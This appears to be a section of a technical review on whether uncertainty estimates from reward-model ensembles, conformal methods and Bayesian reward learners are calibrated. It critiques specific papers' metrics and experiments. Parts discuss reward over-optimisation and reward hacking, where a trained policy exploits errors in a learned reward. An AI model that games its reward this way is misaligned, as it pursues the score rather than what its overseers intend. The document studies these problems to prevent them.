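Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a reward model that scores two responses $r$ and $r'$ predicts that a person prefers the one scored $r$ with probability $\sigma(r-r')$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. To test these predictions, one sorts $n$ held-out comparisons into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by predicted probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then

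$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency in }B_m-\text{average prediction in }B_m\bigr|$$

For example, take 100 comparisons in three bins:

| Comparisons | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, so the predictions are off by seven percentage points on average.

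Like good coverage, a low ECE doesn't show that a model has learned anything. The order of responses in a pair is arbitrary, so careful testers count every pair in both orders. A model that predicts 50% for every pair then has an ECE of zero. But sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE. With 1,000 comparisons in ten equal bins and predictions spread evenly between 50% and 100%, it is about 0.03.

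The ECE also usually leaves out the ensemble's spread. Suppose five members put the reward difference between two responses at −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 2, which gives a preference probability of 88%. Averaging the five members' probabilities instead gives a more cautious 73%, much as averaging did for QVIRL's held-out predictions. An ECE computed from the 88% tests only the average reward, so a single model that produced the same average rewards would get the same result.

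### Four methods compared in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four common ways of adding uncertainty to a language reward model:

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 low-rank adapters, each a small set of extra weights added to the language model |
| Dropout | 20 random masks applied before the last layer of one fine-tuned model |
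| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian posterior over the weights of a single last layer |

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 AI-labelled comparisons, and also trained on two other preference datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested the methods on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The underlying language models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork versions of Qwen 3 already trained as reward models on 26 million comparisons. The researchers ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, because these methods need more compute.

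ECE on RewardBench typically stayed below 0.10 for all four methods. Smaller models made many predictions near 50%, which keeps ECE low but gives little information about which response is better, and they were slightly overconfident in predictions further from 50%. The tuning procedure had already discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation set, so good calibration on UltraFeedback would partly be a result of that selection. The tuning did not use RewardBench, so the RewardBench results are a fairer test.

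*RewardUQ* also tests the spread, but only through its effect on preferences. It gives each response an interval of its average reward plus or minus a multiple of the spread. It then calculates a lower bound on the probability that one response is preferred to another, using the bottom of the first response's interval and the top of the second's. A second calibration error penalises lower bounds that exceed the observed preference frequency. This error was typically below 0.04, but was much higher for the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

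This second error only penalises bounds that are too tight. A lower bound of 0% and an upper bound of 100% for every comparison would score perfectly. To reward useful bounds, the paper ranks methods by a different score. It calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Let $w$ be the share of correct predictions, $c$ the share that are confident and correct, and $f$ the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

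$$\frac{c}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{f}{(1-w)+0.2w}$$

A method that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident on 50 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, scores 0.48. If it were confident on all 100, it would score 0.40, so the score does penalise overconfidence. But a method that is right 90% of the time and always confident scores 0.62, even though its intervals carry no information. The ranking therefore depends on accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

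The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice between these two methods mattered less than the starting model. Both did much better on Skywork models, which are already tuned for reward prediction, than on generic ones, because they rely on the language model's features. On generic models, the LoRA ensemble and dropout scored higher than either head method because they also adapt the language model. The paper concludes that most earlier work, which started from generic models, could have done better by starting from a reward-tuned model.

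The Bayesian head shows how far these intervals can be from credible intervals. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The usual Gaussian approximation has the inverse covariance

$$H=\sum \sigma'(r^+-r^-)\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, and the standard deviation of a response's reward is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. To save computing, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor $\sigma'$, following earlier work. This factor never exceeds 1/4, so omitting it makes the standard deviation at most half as large wherever the data dominate the prior. The paper then draws its bounds only half a standard deviation either side of the mean. In those directions, the interval holds at most about 20% of the approximate posterior. That doesn't make it useless for ranking, but nobody should read it as a 90% interval.

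### A calibration error near 0.5

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger errors. It compares a fully fine-tuned reward model with two five-member LoRA ensembles, one of which had an extra training term that pushes the members apart. The comparison used human choices between answers from a digital assistant, and Reddit summaries relabelled by another reward model.

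| Task | Method | Accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Single model | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| Summaries | LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| Summaries | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Assistant | Single model | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Assistant | LoRA ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Assistant | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 0.720 | 0.485 |

These figures are implausible as ordinary calibration errors. A model with 70% accuracy would have an error of 0.20 if its confidence were always 50%, and 0.30 if it were always 100%.

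The published definition probably explains them. Zhai and colleagues sort pairs into 15 bins by the difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected response. If the difference is signed, the model is right about every pair in a positive bin and wrong about every pair in a negative bin. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident about each of ten pairs and right about seven. The seven correct pairs fall in a bin with an accuracy of 1 and an average probability of 0.7, and the other three fall in a bin with an accuracy of 0 and an average probability of 0.3. Both gaps are 0.3, so the perfectly calibrated model gets a calibration error of 0.30.

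As predictions get closer to 50%, this score approaches 0.5, and the paper's rescaling pushes them there. Reward models differ in scale, so Zhai and colleagues stretch or shrink each model's differences until the largest one in the test set corresponds to 99% confidence. A pair with a tenth of that difference then gets 61%. If one outlier doubles the largest difference, the same pair gets 56%, although nothing about it has changed. (Correct probabilities would still keep the score at or below 0.5. The paper's last expression for the preference probability has its sign reversed, and with that version the score can land on either side, which would account for the 0.515.)

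The table is therefore weak evidence that these models were badly calibrated, and equally weak evidence that the ensembles improved calibration. One could settle both questions by choosing the scale that maximises the likelihood of the labels in a validation set, then computing the ordinary ECE on the test set.

### Does the spread match the error?

To find out whether the spread matches the error, testers need a true reward, and in language work they usually appoint one. A "gold" reward model, often larger than the ones under test, plays the part of the human. The test then resembles the coverage tests on gridworlds:

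1. Have the gold model label pairs of responses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
2. Train the ensemble on those labels only.
3. For new pairs, compute each member's reward difference, then the mean and standard deviation $s$ across members.
4. Check how often an interval around the mean contains the gold difference.
5. Group the pairs by $s$ and compare the typical error in each group with its spread.

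Random labels fix the scale of a reward model's scores. If the response with the higher gold-model score is always labelled as preferred, training can often keep improving the fit by increasing the differences between scores, so the scale depends on when training stops.

Step 3 uses score differences because comparison data can't identify a constant added to both scores. Suppose three ensemble members score one response 1, 4 and 7, and another 0, 3 and 6. Each response's scores have a standard deviation of 3, but every member scores the first response exactly 1 higher. Intervals of two standard deviations around each mean score overlap almost completely, and the resulting bounds on the preference probability run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem for ensembles with a training term that pulls scores towards zero, which the paper calls crucial and often overlooked.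 In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) show ten identically configured reward models giving widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be real disagreement, but one answer's scores aren't enough to distinguish it from arbitrary constants.

The interval also has to allow for the small number of ensemble members. Even if five members and the true reward were all independent draws from one normal distribution, the members' mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations would contain the true reward only 79% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires a multiplier of 2.34.

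Step 5 distinguishes a spread that is too small from one that is uninformative. With five ideal members, the typical error is about 1.1 times the spread. Suppose pairs with a spread of 0.5 have a typical error of 1.5, and pairs with a spread of 1 have a typical error of 3. The ensemble is overconfident by a factor of 2.7, but its spread is larger for the pairs with larger errors, so multiplying every spread by 2.7 would fix it. If both groups had a typical error of 2, no single multiplier would correct both.

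Early evidence on language models was discouraging. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving studied reward ensembles for summarisation whose members were separate final layers on a shared language model. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that ensembling improved calibration in that study, but that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's error. One would expect this if averaging improved the preference probabilities but the members still made the same mistakes as one another.

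### Shared pre-training and shared mistakes

Members of a language reward ensemble usually start from the same pre-trained model and learn from the same labels. If longer answers tend to be better in the training data and the pre-trained model represents length prominently, every member can learn to reward length. They then all give a long, repetitive answer a high score, and their close agreement looks like confidence. Freezing the language model limits the ensemble further, because no head can use information that the shared features have lost.

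If each member's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 2 and a private part with standard deviation 1, the spread among members reflects only the private part. With five members, a nominal 90% interval that includes the correction for small ensembles contains the true reward 68% of the time. With hundreds of members, coverage falls to 59%, because the interval narrows while averaging removes only the private errors.

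Separate pre-training should help, and there is some evidence that it does. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members come from pre-training runs with different seeds. The study's title says that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. But separate pre-training can't remove a mistake in the labels. If labellers preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, every member would learn that preference.

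Training the members to disagree, as Zhai and colleagues do with an extra training term, takes fewer resources and may well produce more useful warnings. However, the size of the spread then depends partly on the weight of that term, much as the width of AVRIL's intervals depended on λ in the gridworld tests. A researcher can therefore increase the disagreement even when the data are no less informative about the reward.

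### Conformal intervals and their guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It measures a model's errors on held-out examples and widens the intervals until they would have covered enough of them, so it doesn't need a correct posterior. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models that predict numerical ratings. Their method, UARM, works as follows:

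1. Train a model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating a response will receive. The gaps between neighbouring quantiles form bins that should each hold the same probability.
2. For each held-out example, count the fewest bins $m$ for which the shortest run of $m$ neighbouring bins contains the real rating.
3. Sort these counts. With 999 held-out examples and a 90% target, take the 900th smallest, $\hat m$.
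4. For a new response, report the shortest run of $\hat m$ bins.

If the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its count is at or below $\hat m$ at least 90% of the time. This follows from the same argument used for ranks in simulation-based calibration, with real ratings in place of simulated rewards.

The guarantee is an average over responses, so 90% coverage could mean 95% on the ordinary four-fifths and 70% on the unusual fifth. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage holds for nearly every individual response as the held-out set grows, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and the ratings for each response have a single peak. Their theorem for the average guarantee lists only exchangeability as an assumption, but the proof also requires each interval to contain all the shorter ones. This can fail when ratings have two peaks, because the shortest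 single bin may lie at one peak and the shortest pair of bins at the other. A rating in that single bin then counts as covered at $m=1$ but falls outside the interval for $m=2$.

The paper compares UARM with other methods on three datasets. It measures each method's prediction error on the half of the test examples to which that method assigned the lowest uncertainty. The table below shows some of the UltraFeedback results. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the variance of the real ratings in each method's half, calculated from the other two columns.

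| Method | R² | Mean squared error | Variance of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty (random half) | 0.563 | 1.481 | 3.4 |
| Split conformal | 0.609 | 1.345 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 0.607 | 0.949 | 2.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.632 | 0.473 | 1.3 |
| CLEAR | 0.770 | 0.432 | 1.9 |
| UARM | 0.794 | 0.383 | 1.9 |

UARM had the highest R² and the lowest error on all three datasets. Much of the deep ensemble's large drop in error relative to a random half comes from selecting responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. Its R², which accounts for this, rises only from 0.563 to 0.632. Both scores also depend on how accurate the predictions are, so a more accurate model could score higher even if its uncertainty estimates were no better at identifying its errors.

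A method's error on the half of responses it rates most certain doesn't show whether its intervals have the right coverage. Basic split conformal prediction gives every response an interval of the same width. Its coverage can be exactly 90%, but the widths don't distinguish doubtful responses from safe ones, so its error is close to that of a random half. Another method could rank responses well with intervals that are five times too narrow. Reporting coverage and width beside the errors would show which methods rank responses well and also have the right coverage.

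The conformal intervals are meant to contain a rating from the dataset, so they widen when raters disagree, even if the model estimates the average rating precisely. A reward posterior describes uncertainty about the reward itself, which more data can reduce. Treating a conformal interval as a credible interval for the reward confuses these two kinds of uncertainty.

### What optimisation does to the spread

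Training a language model against a reward ensemble changes which responses the ensemble scores. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the score from the learned reward usually keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls. This is over-optimisation, and researchers track uncertainty during training to notice it in time.

Selecting the response with the highest estimated reward can make an ensemble miscalibrated, even if its spread was accurate beforehand. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the ensemble's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, which the ensemble reports correctly. A 90% interval around any one estimate contains the true reward 90% of the time. But the highest of the 100 estimates is 2.5 too high on average, and its interval contains the true reward only 0.6% of the time. An exact posterior under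 a correct model would stay calibrated after this selection, but an ensemble's mean and spread may not.

Conformal intervals are vulnerable for the same reason. Responses from a language model that has trained against the reward are not exchangeable with held-out examples from the original dataset, so the 90% coverage guarantee no longer holds when a user needs it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shifts may affect reliability, and leave broader tests of training with UARM to later work.

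One can test whether the ensemble's spread stays calibrated under optimisation by saving the language model at several points in training and sampling responses from each. The ensemble's rewards have to be converted to the gold model's units once, using responses from the starting model, and that conversion then has to stay fixed. Coverage and typical error at each checkpoint show whether the spread grows as fast as the error. If the spread grows from 1 to 3 while the typical error grows from 1 to 6, the intervals become half as wide as they should be, even though the spread has increased.

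Zhai and colleagues come close to this test. They measure how far the trained language model has moved from the starting model by KL divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the trained model's responses. The plain LoRA ensemble's uncertainty grew quickly between divergences of 0 and 50, which made good responses hard to distinguish from those of over-optimised models, at roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty grew more gradually over the whole range, which is better for a warning signal. But almost any measure of unfamiliarity would rise with divergence, and the curve doesn't show whether the uncertainty was the right size or whether it was largest for the worst responses at a given divergence. The experiment produced the ensemble scores and gold scores needed to test both.

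Zhai and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's spread from the reward during training. On the summarisation task, over four seeds, training on the ensemble's average score led to clear over-optimisation, even when the members were diverse. With the penalty, the gold score no longer collapsed, but the learned reward ended up lower. They suggest this may be because the penalty also discourages good responses that are unfamiliar.

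Ahmed and colleagues tested an ensemble of three linear heads on a shared language model, which they trained along with the heads. They used the lowest of the three scores as the reward and compared the results with those from three separate reward models and from a single one. The learned rewards came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and the gold scores from a 6.7-billion-parameter model of the same family. Over three seeds, the single reward model led to over-optimisation, while the shared model did about as well as the three separate models and needed less memory and time. Because the gold model is from the same family, it may share some of the ensemble's errors, which the experiment would miss.

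During training, Banerjee and colleagues penalise departures from the starting language model more heavily for responses with a high reward variance. In a toy problem with three options, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than random choice from 39% to 0.15%. The supporting theorem assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent across responses, which excludes the shared mistakes described above.

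In their language-model experiments, they trained 80 models with the variance term and 80 without it for each combination of language model and reward. Gold scores varied less across the runs that used the variance term. In some combinations, a large language model supplied an interval for each response, and the researchers defined the true reward as the interval's midpoint. These runs can't test whether the intervals are calibrated, because each interval contains the true reward by definition. The other combinations used ten trained reward models and a separate gold model, a setup that could test calibration.

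### Less over-optimisation is not evidence of calibration

A successful training run can't show that an ensemble's spread has the right size. There are several reasons, and the simplest is that the penalty on the spread has an adjustable weight. If every spread were divided by ten and the weight multiplied by ten, training would proceed exactly as before. Papers nevertheless often base claims about uncertainty on successful training. Zhai and colleagues, for example, conclude that their ensemble quantifies uncertainty satisfactorily, partly on the grounds that the penalty prevented over-optimisation.

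Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain what the common penalties assume. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse, at a price $\beta$ for departing from the stated one. (This β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) The resulting cautious reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

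For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, this equals $\mu - s^2/(2\beta)$. For an ensemble, it approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. The three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023 (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) are special cases or approximations of this one formula.

The formula sets the weight on the variance at $1/2\beta$, but practitioners usually tune it. Hahami and colleagues write that a tuned weight "may be absorbing miscalibration". If the correct standard deviation is 2 and the ensemble's is 1, the variance is four times too small, and a weight four times larger exactly cancels the error. With the theoretical weight, the error would show up as too little caution. Their paper contains a derivation but no experiments, so it is not yet known whether the theoretical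 weight works in practice.

The variance rule would be hard to use with small ensembles anyway. With five members drawn from a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of 71%. The normal approximation can also cause errors by itself. If eight of ten members score a response 5 and two score it 0, then with β = 0.5 the exact formula gives 0.80, while the variance rule gives −0.44, which is lower than any member's score.

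An ensemble can also help when its spread is ignored. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, used three reward models both to pick the best of 50 to 200 responses and to train a language model. GPT-4 judged the results against a fixed baseline, and ensembles won more often than single reward models. Using the average score as the reward worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of the spread from it, because the gain came mostly from a more accurate average.

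Ahmed and colleagues checked their three heads against held-out preferences and found the minimum of the heads' scores "technically miscalibrated", because its high-confidence predictions were right more often than their stated confidence implied. They nevertheless prefer this deliberately distorted reward because its pessimism seems to restrain training. That is a reasonable engineering choice, and it shows directly that miscalibrated scores can reduce over-optimisation.

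Finally, a penalty may work only because it keeps the language model closer to where it started. Comparing gold scores at equal divergence partly controls for this, and Zhai and colleagues report higher gold scores with less divergence on summaries. A stronger control would shuffle the spreads among responses to the same prompt before applying the penalty. This would leave the average penalty on a given set of responses unchanged but would no longer direct it at the responses with the most ensemble disagreement. If training went just as well, matching the penalty to each response's spread had not helped. Worse training would show that the spread did identify risky responses, though its size would still need a coverage test.

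## Wrong demonstrator models and priors, in simulation and with people

An algorithm can compute a reward posterior exactly and still mislead its user, because the calculation depends on how the learner thinks people turn rewards into actions. A case with two possible rewards shows how much this matters. Action A is worth either 1 more or 1 less than action B, with equal prior odds, and the person has chosen A two more times than B. Under the Boltzmann formula, each extra choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by $e^{\beta}$, so

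$$P(\text{A is better}\mid D)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

A learner that assumes β = 2 assigns a 98% probability to A being better. If the person's β is actually 0.5, A is better in only 73% of such cases.

The opposite mistake makes the learner underconfident. If it assumes β = 0.5 and the person's β is 2, its confidence is 73% but it is right 98% of the time. This is safer but wasteful, since the learner will request demonstrations it doesn't need.

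More data helps with some mistakes in the demonstrator model and makes others worse. The table compares two people, both of whom the learner models with β = 2. One has β = 0.5 and picks the better action 62% of the time. The other is short-sighted and picks the worse action 55% of the time, because that action's benefits come sooner. Each cell gives the learner's average confidence in the reward it favours, followed by how often that reward is the true one.

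| Choices observed | Noisier than assumed | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88%, right 62% | 88%, right 45% |
| 5 | 93%, right 72% | 93%, right 41% |
| 25 | 98%, right 90% | 97%, right 31% |
| 101 | 99.9%, right 99% | 99%, right 16% |

The learner is overconfident at first with the noisy person, but the evidence favors the right reward and accuracy rises to match the confidence. With the short-sighted person, each extra choice is on average evidence for the wrong reward. The stated confidence looks much the same in both columns, so a user can't tell from it which person the learner is observing.

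### The mismatch experiment

To measure the damage, an experimenter generates demonstrations with one model and infers the reward with another:

1. Choose a demonstrator model with an adjustable mismatch, such as a planning horizon, where one setting reproduces the learner's own model.
2. Draw true rewards from the learner's prior and simulate demonstrations at each setting.
3. Run the same inference every time, without telling the learner about the mismatch.
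4. Plot coverage against the size of the mismatch, with interval width beside it, and repeat with more demonstrations.

The setting with no mismatch is the control. If 90% intervals don't have 90% coverage there, the computation is wrong and the rest of the plot is hard to interpret. A small set of candidate rewards helps because the computer can then apply Bayes' rule exactly. The reward also needs a fixed scale, since otherwise the learner can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward (see the section on predictive checks).

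Brown and Niekum (2018) come closest to this design. In gridworlds, they varied β with a demonstrator who made random mistakes, and counted how often the bound on policy loss held. Most other mismatch studies instead measure the error in the inferred reward.

### Small modelling errors and reward error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator gives a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's.

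Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows, discouragingly, that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who matches the learner's model arbitrarily closely, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is more than half the maximum possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny window around each action in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right, because a real person's biases don't depend on which actions the experimenter will later record.

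Their second theorem is more hopeful. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the maximum-likelihood estimate under the wrong model. If the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere with curvature at least $c$, then on average

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. With plenty of data, the wrong model fits the behaviour best at $\tilde\theta$, but its fit there can exceed its fit at $\theta^*$ by at most the divergence. Since the fit falls off at least as fast as a parabola, $\theta^*$ can't be far from the peak.

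The curvature condition fails if, as a reward parameter rises, an action becomes less attractive and then attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 gridworld in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The likelihood can then have two peaks, and a small modelling error might determine which is higher.

Even when the condition holds, the error can be large if the constant $c$ is small. In the two-action example, suppose the gap can be any number from −1 to 1 and the learner assumes β = 0.5. The short-sighted person's behaviour then diverges from the model by only 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the noisy person modelled with β = 2. But $c$ is also about 0.06, so the theorem allows a squared error of about 2, and the learner does estimate a gap of −0.4 when the true gap is +1. A small divergence can therefore cause a larger error than a large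 divergence if it is systematic.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three gridworlds where a person can settle for a nearby reward of 1 or risk crossing lava for a larger one. The simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, or discounted the future too heavily. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In every case, smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors, with no sudden jumps.

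This is good news for anyone who wants to improve models of people, but it is weak evidence about calibration, because maximum likelihood returns one reward with no interval, so there was no coverage to measure. A small, constant reward error can also sharply reduce coverage as data accumulate. Suppose the wrong model always shifts an estimate by 0.1, and the posterior's standard deviation is 0.2 after 25 demonstrations. A 90% interval then contains the true value 86% of the time. After 400 demonstrations, the standard deviation is 0.05 and coverage is 36%. After 2,500, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the interval almost never contains the true value.

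### Systematic biases can make inference worse than the prior

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, did compute posteriors. They simulated a range of biases by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each action:

| Part of the equation | Bias |
|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | Optimism, pessimism, or overestimating one's control over chance |
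| Reward | Feeling losses more strongly than gains |
| Sum of rewards over time | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness |

The main test used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. There were 64 candidate rewards, few enough for exact Bayesian inference, and demonstrations of up to 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored each posterior by its log loss, minus the natural log of the probability it gives to the true reward. A learner that ignores the demonstrations and gives every candidate equal probability scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

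When the learner modelled biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the log loss was much higher than with the correct model, and sometimes higher than the prior's. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a wrong demonstrator model breaks calibration, even though nobody counted how often intervals contained the true reward. If a posterior's stated probabilities match the frequencies, its average log loss can't exceed the prior's, because at worst it is no more informative than the prior. A higher loss therefore means the posterior was confidently wrong too often. The same happens in the opening example when A leads by two choices and the person's β is 0.5. Stating 98% gives an average log loss of 1.09, while ignoring the choices gives 0.69.

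In one of their gridworlds, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The learner assumes the person saw both and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar mistake in shopping. If a person had no real chance to judge the cheaper product on its merits, a robot that doesn't know this will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one for the true reward, and shifts its belief strongly towards the opposite reward.

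The model doesn't have to be perfect, though. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future steeply, also did better than one that assumed neither.

A demonstrator's bias can make the reward easier to infer if it is modelled correctly. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same way under all of them, so the posterior barely moved from the prior (an information gain of 0.004, where 1.39 would identify the reward). A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, depending on how much they valued speed, and the gain rose to 0.696. Good coverage would again be easy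 to achieve and uninformative for the seven-step driver.

### Setting β too high and too low

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) directly studied the effect of assuming a wrong β in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated person moved around a 10×10 grid of coloured cells, and the learner had to infer the value of each of four colours. The learner computed an exact posterior over 1,000 candidate reward vectors of fixed length. They compared a default of β = 1 with the true β and with a β fitted in advance. To fit β, they gave the simulated person four known rewards to pursue and collected five responses for each.

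The default β did badly when the person was noisier than that value implies, while the fitted β did almost as well as the true one. Setting β too low did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues explain that if the person never makes mistakes, no reward explains their choices better than the true one at any β, but once they make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. This is also why Brown and Niekum's bounds failed at large β.

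They advise choosing a low β when in doubt. This is sensible for choosing a policy, but their measure of success can't show whether the posterior is calibrated. They found the best policy for the posterior's average reward and calculated how much return it lost. Two posteriors with the same average give the same policy, even if one is ten times wider. A second measure, the squared error of the average reward, got worse when β was too low, but it also ignores the posterior's width.

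Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment, though often much less than knowing the bias did. When a person had both biases, the share of achievable return lost was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic.

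A good fit to the behaviour didn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward either. For an extremely short-sighted person, the Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted β hardly changed between known rewards. But nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, and the learner still did worse than one that accounted for the short-sightedness.

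The table shows what each simulation measured.

| Study | Mismatch | Measure | Coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | False beliefs, short-sightedness, incomplete training | Squared reward error | No, single estimates only |
| Chan and colleagues | Many biases, modelled as Boltzmann | Log loss of an exact posterior | No, but detects overconfidence |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Wrong β and three biases | Lost return and squared reward error | No |
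| Brown and Niekum | Random mistakes, several values of β | How often the loss bound held | Yes, for policy loss |

Chan and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues had exact posteriors and known rewards, so they could have reported coverage with almost no extra computation.

### A wrong prior

None of these studies varied the prior, but the toy model from the first section shows what to expect when it is wrong. The learner's prior for a state's reward has a standard deviation of 1, and each observation has noise of the same size. Suppose the real population is more diverse than the learner assumes, with a standard deviation of 2.

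| Observations | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 89% |

More demonstrations gradually correct a wrong prior, whereas they worsened the shifted estimate above. But they correct it only for states they provide information about. If no demonstration reaches a state, its coverage stays at 59% however many are collected. A mismatch experiment should therefore report coverage separately for visited and unvisited states, since the average over both depends on how many of each the experimenter included.

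### Detecting that a feature is missing

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers people who care about something that the robot's reward model leaves out. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner will still pick whichever available reward explains the push best, without checking whether any of them explains it well.

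Their remedy is to infer β along with the reward. If $\theta$ stands for the reward parameters and $u$ for a new demonstration or correction, the robot updates a joint belief

$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

If some reward explains the person's behaviour, high values of β fit well. If every reward makes the behaviour look almost random, the robot's belief moves towards β near zero, and the robot learns little from the push. A low β is then a sign that the reward class may be inadequate.

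This also helps with an ordinary wrong β. In the two-action example, a learner with equal prior odds on β = 0.5 and β = 2 assigns an 88% probability to A being better after two choices of A and none of B, which is a compromise between the two models. After eleven choices of A and nine of B, the lead is the same but the probability is 73%, because someone with β = 2 would hardly ever be so inconsistent. The method works here because the size of the reward gap is fixed at 1.

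Bobu and colleagues tested this approach on a seven-jointed robot arm, using people's demonstrations of movement tasks and a user study in which people physically corrected the robot. They call the results promising, but note that the tasks had only a few possible reward features. They also point out a more basic limit, which is that the robot may find a reward that explains a person's behaviour fairly well, with a little noise, even when the person wants something outside the robot's model.

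For example, suppose the person wants the cup near the table, and the robot's only feature is the cup's distance to a laptop on the table. If eight of ten pushes also bring the cup closer to the laptop, the best-fitting β is 1.4 for a gap of 1, which isn't alarming. At that β, the robot is 99.98% confident that the person wants cups near laptops. Unlike collecting more pushes in the same room, moving the laptop off the table would expose the mistake.

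A low β is ambiguous too, because either a missing feature or a clumsy person could cause it. Having the same person first do a task with a known reward could separate the two. If their β is 2 there and 0.2 on the task of interest, a missing feature is the more likely explanation, although the second task may just be harder.

### People's rewards are unobserved

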